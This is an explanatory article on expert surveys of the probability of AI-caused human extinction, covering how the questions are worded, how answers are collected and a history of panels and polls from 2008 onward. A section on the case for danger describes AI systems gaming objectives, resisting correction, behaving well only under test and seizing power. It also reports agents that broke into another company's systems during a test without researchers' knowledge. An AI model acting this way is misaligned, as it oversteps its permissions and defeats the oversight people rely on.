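# Expert opinion on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity

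## What experts are asked about AI and human survival

Since about 2008, researchers have asked computer scientists, artificial intelligence (AI) safety specialists and professional forecasters how likely advanced AI is to end humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Either outcome would be called an existential catastrophe. People in the field informally call a person's estimate of this probability P(doom).

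The answers look hard to reconcile. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives their median answer (the middle one when all are ranked) as 10%. The median was 25% among 59 leading figures in the existential-risk and AI safety communities who answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit on the subject. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, produced a figure near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

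Some of that gap is real disagreement, but the three groups also answered different questions. The AI authors gave odds for extinction or an equally severe loss of power, with no time limit. The summit attendees gave odds for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the published result does not specify a cause, so it may include causes other than AI. The tournament figure covers only extinction caused by AI within this century.

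### Outcome, period, condition and respondents

Every question experts are asked about AI and human survival has an outcome, a time period, a condition (sometimes unstated) and a set of respondents, and changing any of these can change the resulting estimate.

Extinction means that no humans are left, while disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. AI Impacts combines the two outcomes in its standard wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she wanted to include scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a 10% answer is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote about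 other disasters when given the chance to comment.

"Catastrophe" on its own usually means something less severe than an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects something like 10% of the world's population but from which humanity eventually recovers, and an existential risk as one that permanently rules out recovery. The existential category includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Specifying a death count makes the question clearer. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

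Experts are sometimes asked about far less severe outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the chance of outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That death threshold is about 800 times lower than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, and a large enough financial loss would qualify even with no deaths. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. Someone could agree with all of these ratings and still think it almost impossible that AI will cause human extinction.

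Some questions ask about the next five years, while others set no end date. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period before 2050, in a poll summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. If a person's beliefs are consistent, a longer period or a wider outcome can only raise their probability or leave it unchanged. For example, someone who gives 5% to extinction within 100 years must give at least 5% to extinction at any time. One person can therefore give different numbers for different questions without changing their mind. Two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, can be consistent for this reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list of P(doom) estimates that puts him at 50%, with no end date. In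 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate for AI killing everyone within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Reports also sometimes misstate the period an estimate covers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

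The condition is whatever respondents have to take for granted. The most important one concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It is enough that such machines are feasible; nobody has to have adopted them. One of their questions tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then asks how good or bad it will be in the long run. Another simply asks about "future AI advances", which leaves respondents to weigh for themselves whether HLMI ever arrives. The two kinds of answer are related by

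P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI).

Suppose someone thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and that AI is otherwise harmless. That person would answer 20% to a conditional question, which assumes HLMI arrives this century, and 10% to an unconditional one.

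Questions can also set conditions about policy. The 272 experts rated each risk first assuming business as usual, then assuming that people adopt cost-effective mitigations, which lowered every rating. If a question doesn't specify a policy condition, the answer partly reflects the respondent's own guess about regulation. One reader replying to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued on this basis that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to step in, so their optimism is a poor argument for governments staying out.

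Answers also vary with who is asked. In 2023, published AI researchers gave a median of 5% in response to the standard AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked an adapted version beforehand, gave a median in the 40–60% range. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. They also point out that people who attend an event on existential risk are self-selected. Another team put the question to 241 language models and reported a figure of 10% in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

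| Study | Outcome | Period | Condition | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI author survey, main question (2024) | AI causes extinction or equally severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Authors at six AI venues |
| AI author survey, long-run question (2023) | "Extremely bad" results, e.g. extinction | Long run | HLMI exists at some point | Authors at six AI venues |
| Summit survey (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | Before 2100 | None stated | 59 existential-risk and AI safety figures |
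| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI | This century | None stated | Specialists and practised forecasters |
| Study of 24 AI risks (2025) | E.g. over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | 272 experts from 37 countries |
| Svenska Dagbladet poll | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control | Before 2050 | None stated | 50 Nordic researchers and experts |

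### What the percentages mean

An expert who puts the chance of human extinction by AI at 10% is stating a degree of belief, which is how strongly they expect it given the evidence they have. If the answer is sincere, they should find extinction exactly as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can work out the yearly chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can work out the chance of extinction by AI this way.

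Researchers can check a forecaster's probabilities by looking at many forecasts together. If about one in ten of the events the forecaster gave a 10% chance happened, the forecaster is well calibrated. This method doesn't work for a single event such as human extinction. If humanity is still around in 2100, that will not settle whether 3% or 25% was the better estimate in 2026, and after an extinction no one would be left to evaluate the forecasts.

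Some experts refuse to answer for this kind of reason. Omni reports that in the Nordic poll, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and a third group said far too little is known to give an estimate. In the interview in which he endorsed 10%, Hinton also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Grace defends asking anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she argues that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to refute that. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides to rush or restrain a technology is acting on some view of the future, whether or not anyone writes down the odds. This seems right, but the figures can only show that many researchers take the risk seriously, not that the risk is 10%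 rather than 4%. Grace wants readers to treat them as rough estimates.

### How researchers collect the numbers

Elicitation is any structured procedure for getting people to state their probabilities. The simplest form is the one-off poll, in which the organisers ask a chosen group a short list of questions once and publish the tally. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers this way in the first days of October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Polls like this are quick, but they give a single result with nothing to compare it to, and in a sample of 103 each person shifts that result by about one percentage point.

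Repeated surveys ask the same questions at intervals. The main example is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write individually to every author they can reach from a set of publication venues (six since 2023, two before that). They keep the topic vague in the invitation so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to reply, and they pay respondents and send reminders. They also randomly assign respondents different versions of some questions to see how much the wording affects the answers. Because the questions barely change between rounds, a shift in the answers is some evidence that opinion in the profession has shifted. It doesn't show that particular people have changed their minds, since each round draws on a new year's authors.

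In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on many precisely worded questions. Some are settled within months or a few years, and the organisers score those forecasts against what happened. They can then identify superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, and compare their views with those of specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs an ongoing project that collects predictions about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and measures their accuracy over time. But the scored questions all concern the near future, and skill at those may or may not carry over to a question about 2100.

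The study of 24 AI risks used the Delphi method, which is meant for fields with little hard data. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts rated the risks anonymously, saw how the others had answered and why, and revised their ratings. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and sharing reasons can correct misunderstandings. But the experts still see where the group stands, so a narrower spread of ratings in the last round could come from better arguments or just from drift towards the middle.

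After any of these procedures, someone has to reduce hundreds of answers to one number, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents at or below it and half at or above. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 19.4%. Answers to the December 2024 survey had a similar spread. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio, and Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents were at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above.

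The mean is higher than the median because answers can fall at most ten points below a median of 10% but up to ninety points above it. The same thing happens with dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a much older poll in which respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 for the arrival of human-level machines. In one of the poll's four groups, the median year for a 50% chance was 2048 and the mean was 2092, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a correspondingly early one. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. The mean gives more weight to the most alarmed respondents, which is a strength if they know something the others don't and a weakness otherwise.

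### The basic case for danger and the basic case against

The argument for danger starts from how developers train AI systems. A system trained towards an objective may satisfy it in a way the developers never intended, which Grey and Segerie call specification gaming. Or it may learn a different goal from the one they had in mind. In a weak system this is a nuisance. In a system much more capable than people it could be fatal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and hardly any goal is achievable once someone has switched the system off. So a system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gather power and resist correction, even without any hostility to people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, in which he says the more probable danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way"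 and wipes out humanity while pursuing something else. A system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to behave well during testing, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Hinton lists persuasion, engineered viruses and cyberattacks as ways advanced AI could threaten humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of the view, that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. They argue that nothing limits machine ability to the human level, and that engineers cannot read a system's plans from a neural network they trained rather than designed. In a slower version, no system attacks anyone, but people hand over one decision after another until they no longer have a say.

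There is now some evidence for the first steps of the argument. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reports. They did this during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it, according to Insider.gr. This is a clear case of capable systems using harmful means towards a goal that people had given them, but not of systems that had lasting aims of their own or that people were unable to stop.

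One of several arguments against the danger is that AI systems remain tools. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that they get better at objectives "supplied by us", such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and that nobody has shown how this would produce a machine that keeps redesigning itself without human help. He grants that some programs already improve parts of their own machinery, but considers this as far from self-sustaining improvement as making a cell's components is from making a living cell. However, a quarter of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AI could already speed up its own development with minimal human involvement. The argument for danger also doesn't require runaway self-improvement, because a system that human engineers had made very capable and given the wrong goal would be enough.

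Sceptics also point out that power requires physical means. Software has no body, and it depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people run and can shut down. The usual answer is that a persuasive system could get people to act for it, or pay them to.

The remaining argument, which engineers tend to find the most natural, is that every technology has faults, which users discover and developers fix. Aircraft and medicines became safer this way. Grey and Segerie object that, by definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. That is true of the catastrophe itself, but it leaves open whether smaller failures of the same kind would come first and whether people would recognise them in time.

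## Early panels and polls, 2008 to 2016

Before 2008, the best-known claims that machines would replace people came from individual technologists. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that machines would overtake humans in the twenty-first century and eventually succeed them. He expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040. He thought of them as humanity's descendants and largely welcomed the succession.

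Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He worried most about self-replication, because a robot or an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, might copy itself, and he wanted researchers to abandon some lines of work. The essay attracted attention in computing, and Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, published a response that July.

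Moravec and Joy spoke only for themselves, and hardly anyone had checked how many researchers agreed with them. One exception was Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, who reported in 1973 on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. He published few details, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* recounts. Some of those polled answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of these called the risk negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming.

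Later polls mostly asked about dates. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. So when the profession began to look into worries like Joy's in 2008, many of its members thought such machines were very far off or impossible.

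### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, all leading researchers in technical AI, were also members.

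AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent computers, citing I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. Good, a statistician, had described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and progress accelerates. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had written about a coming "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms the world in ways people cannot predict. Neither Vinge nor the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, was on the panel.

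The members split into three groups, according to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the report by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman. One group considered the pace of progress and fears about control, another shorter-term problems, and the third ethical and legal questions. The members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of the 25 then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

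Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its history. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But Horvitz and Selman thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had to respond urgently to sudden advances and had recently paused some experiments. AI, in contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This is an early form of the argument that gradual progress leaves time to respond.

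The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, but it still wanted research on the subject. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully and separate the different forms it could take, to help people judge how likely each was.

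The other two groups made more immediate recommendations. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people, and more work on using AI to protect privacy. They also wanted research on defences against malware that learns about its victims, although the panel did not yet know of any criminals or governments using it. One legal question was who should be liable when an autonomous system causes costly harm that nobody foresaw.

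The group on control also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable about them. This is harder to reconcile with the call for research, because some panelists thought the field still needed a better definition of what it would be calling unlikely. Horvitz and Selman also say very little about the scientists' reasons. They note that the public, novelists and futurists tend to dwell on extreme outcomes, which may well be true but has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

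The panel is decent evidence that a group of leading researchers, after months of discussion, were mostly unworried in 2009, but it doesn't show how unworried they were. Horvitz and Selman report no vote and no probabilities, and "overall skepticism" could describe a group in which everyone would have said 0.1% or one in which a sizeable minority would have said 10%. AAAI's president also convened the panel, so its members were not a random sample of the profession. The chairs called their report interim, and a book on the singularity later reprinted it as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

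### Two early polls

The first percentages came from an informal survey of people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Respondents gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and 19% for extinction from all causes combined.

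| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The estimates for AI follow a different pattern from those for the other risks. Respondents thought AI was less likely than nuclear war or a pandemic to kill a million people. But the median for extinction by AI is half the median for a million deaths, while for nuclear war it is only a thirtieth. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. Each median is calculated separately, though, so this may not reflect any one respondent's view.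 If a disaster that large would probably kill everyone, smaller disasters would give less warning of an existential catastrophe from AI than of one from pandemics or war.

There are several reasons to treat the 5% with caution. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but they note that some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case excluding the blanks pushed the medians up. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a possibility a higher total probability when it is broken into parts. They don't say how many people responded. The respondents had chosen to spend several days at a conference on global catastrophes, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers thought.

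The second poll did go to people who worked on AI, but only to participants in AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for specialists in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the broad abilities of a human mind. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the answers of 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

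Most of the questions were about when AI would pass a Turing test (a conversation in which it passes for human), manage third-grade schoolwork, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass humans. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test.

One set of questions asked for the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. Answers varied widely. Four of the 21 people gave more than 60% for all three developers. Only four people gave the same number for all three, and the rest disagreed about which developer would be the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about what its owners would do with it.

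This result doesn't show that a fifth of experts expected AI to be a disaster, because each respondent is nearly five percentage points of the sample and the question didn't specify extinction or anything close to it. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to be unusually optimistic about how soon it will arrive. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, concludes more modestly that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration.

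### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom, one of the two people behind the 2008 survey, ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to know what "the best experts" thought, and they approached four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of big claims about progress
- people at two AGI conferences in Oxford
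- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

For its question about danger, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. It defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used for the same term. The paper gives the mean probability for each effect.

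| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
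| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's headline result was that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad (13%) or extremely bad (18%) outcome. That figure depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and they rated existential catastrophe two to four times as likely as the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors did. Weighting each group equally would lower the overall probability of existential catastrophe from 18% to 14%. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI ones. People in those groups therefore knew who was asking, which probably helps explain why they replied so much more often.

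These figures are also means, not medians, so most of the 29 most-cited authors could have answered close to zero and the group would still have averaged 8%.

Müller and Bostrom present the answers as opinions about superintelligence, but the question was about machines roughly as good as a typical human at most jobs. Many respondents did expect one to lead to the other. The median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 75%, although only 50% among the most-cited authors. The median for the first two years was 10%, so most respondents seem to have thought a very abrupt jump was unlikely. Some of their answers about good and bad outcomes may describe a world with human-level machines but nothing more capable.

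More than two-thirds of the people invited never replied. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who told Müller and Bostrom that "just formulating such a questionnaire is biased" and a waste of time. If many others declined for the same reason, the poll overstates how seriously experts took the subject. To check this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. The two respondents from the group of most-cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's mean and median, while the one from the philosophy conference expected it earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Three people are far too few to settle the question, and the comparison covers only their predicted dates, not their views on danger. Müller and Bostrom say they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce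 well-founded predictions.

### The dispute of 2016

Bostrom used the poll in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the case for danger to a wide audience. Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought press coverage of such long-term risks had gone too far. In March 2016 he had AAAI send an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, people honoured for their long records of contribution to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it.

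AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

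Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main point was that Etzioni had asked only about a date, not about a threat to humanity, and a person can think that something is both far off and dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was among the best-known people warning about the risk. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change as well.

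Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agreed. More than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll had thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level machines to become even 50% likely, so Etzioni's result was unsurprising. Bostrom's book also states that its argument doesn't assume that a big breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date precisely, and he personally thought the experts in his poll gave too little weight to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that experts have often been wrong when they were confident that something was far off. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

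Dafoe and Russell are clearly right on the central point. Only the quarter of Fellows who said "never" gave answers that bear directly on the threat, because someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist can't reasonably expect it to kill anyone. That substantial minority gives Etzioni some support, but not enough to justify his headline.

Their own statistic, though, is that more than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's data gave at least a 15% chance to an effect that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This combines existential catastrophe ("extremely bad") with a category that could include mass unemployment ("on balance bad"), and "more than half" of 29 people could be as few as 15. So in 2016 the evidence on how likely leading AI researchers thought extinction was consisted of a mean estimate of 8% from 29 of them.

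In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he and his two critics agreed on judging claims about AI risk by data, and that his article had offered unique data. He did not address the objection that his data were not about AI risk.

### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz had decided that the AAAI panel's questions were too large for a single meeting. He proposed that Stanford University host a programme to assess AI and its effects roughly every five years for at least a century. It began in December 2014 as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed loss of control as one of 18 possible topics. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He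 wrote that studies could reduce people's anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He left the matter more open than the 2009 report had.

AI100's standing committee gave the first Stanford panel a different task, which was to look 15 years ahead at daily life in North American cities. Its 17 members wrote about eight areas, such as transport, healthcare and employment. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel. He and four other members, including Etzioni, had also been on the AAAI panel, so the report was not an entirely independent second opinion.

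AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) opens by claiming that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The words "on the horizon" fit a study that looked 15 years ahead, but "probably even possible" goes well beyond that period, and the overview offers little support for it except that no general-purpose AI existed at the time. Some press coverage was just as reassuring, such as Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*. A critical essay, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, found it surprising that AI researchers, of all people, were now claiming that superintelligent AI could not be built.

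*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) later explained some of the choices behind the report. Barbara Grosz had chaired the standing committee and had also been on the AAAI panel. According to the paper, the panel that wrote the report deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. That approach is reasonable for subjects like traffic and hospitals, but it means the report cannot serve as evidence against the pessimists, since the panel had largely set their position aside before it started.

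Grosz and Stone also say that AI which could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction", and that people wrongly assume a machine that can do one clever thing can do others. This fairly described the systems in use in 2018, each of which had taken years of specialised work. Within about five years, developers were selling language models that could each translate, write code and pass professional exams. This shows how quickly a confident expert view of what AI could do went out of date, though it doesn't show that the panel was wrong about danger.

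Neither panel gave a numerical estimate of the risk. AI Impacts began asking hundreds of AI researchers for one in 2016, the same year as the Stanford report.

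## The repeated survey of AI authors

Most of the early panels and polls drew on small groups of people whom the organisers had picked or already knew. For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts instead invites every author it can reach from a set of leading venues, so it can't skew the result by choosing people who share its views.

The rule also brings in a different kind of expert. The AAAI panel consisted of leading researchers, and Müller and Bostrom sought out the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI had worked in their area of AI for only five years. These respondents know current methods first-hand, but at least half were fairly new to their area.

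### Invitations and replies

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Largely as a result, the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues found that adding these groups had no notable effect on opinion. Such an effect would have made it harder to compare the results with earlier rounds.

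The latest round took place in December 2024. According to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2023 round was much larger, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the page that presents the results, describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

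The people who ignored the invitation may hold different views from those who answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

### How the questionnaire works

Most questions ask for a probability, a future year or a position on a scale. The survey has too many questions for one person to answer, so AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection. The 2023 questionnaire asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners would mistake for a new one by Taylor Swift. Each person gave dates for four tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

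The organisers put some questions to more people than others, partly based on how important they think each question is. The 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that outdo human workers at every task, combines the answers of 1,714 people. Only 774 answered a related question about the automation of every occupation. A headline such as "2,778 researchers say" therefore usually overstates how many people answered the question.

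Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test its own wording. Two random groups differ only by chance, so if they receive different versions of a question, a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. The organisers vary the format of every question about dates in this way. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities and say in how many years an event will become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half see fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each. Each person gets the same format throughout.

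The format strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities collectively forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those given fixed periods forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

Combining the answers about dates takes two steps. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts first finds a smooth curve that passes as close as possible to those three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, in which one number sets the shape of the curve and another its scale. For respondent *i*, the result is F<sub>i</sub>(t), the probability that HLMI becomes feasible within *t* years, for any value of *t*. The second step is to average the curves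 of all N respondents:

F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>N</sub>(t)] / N.

The published date is the year in which F(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%, not the date that the median respondent would give. If three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050 at 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50% and the published date is 2050, even though two of the three think HLMI is unlikely by then.

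Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. For instance, a gamma curve always climbs towards 100% eventually, so it can't fully represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. That shift is minor next to the 17-year gap between the two question formats, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between rounds.

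The answers about danger are simpler to process because each respondent gives a percentage. AI Impacts can take the median or mean without fitting curves.

Some respondents may not read the questions carefully. One set of questions in 2023 asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% (no slower) or 100% (no progress at all) than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood. The questions about extinction are less convoluted, but busy people fill in the survey quickly, and some of the answers are mistakes.

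### The questions about danger

The oldest question about danger dates from 2016 and has almost the same form as Müller and Bostrom's. The main difference is that AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects. These range from "extremely good", such as a rapid increase in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

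*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives these median answers:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

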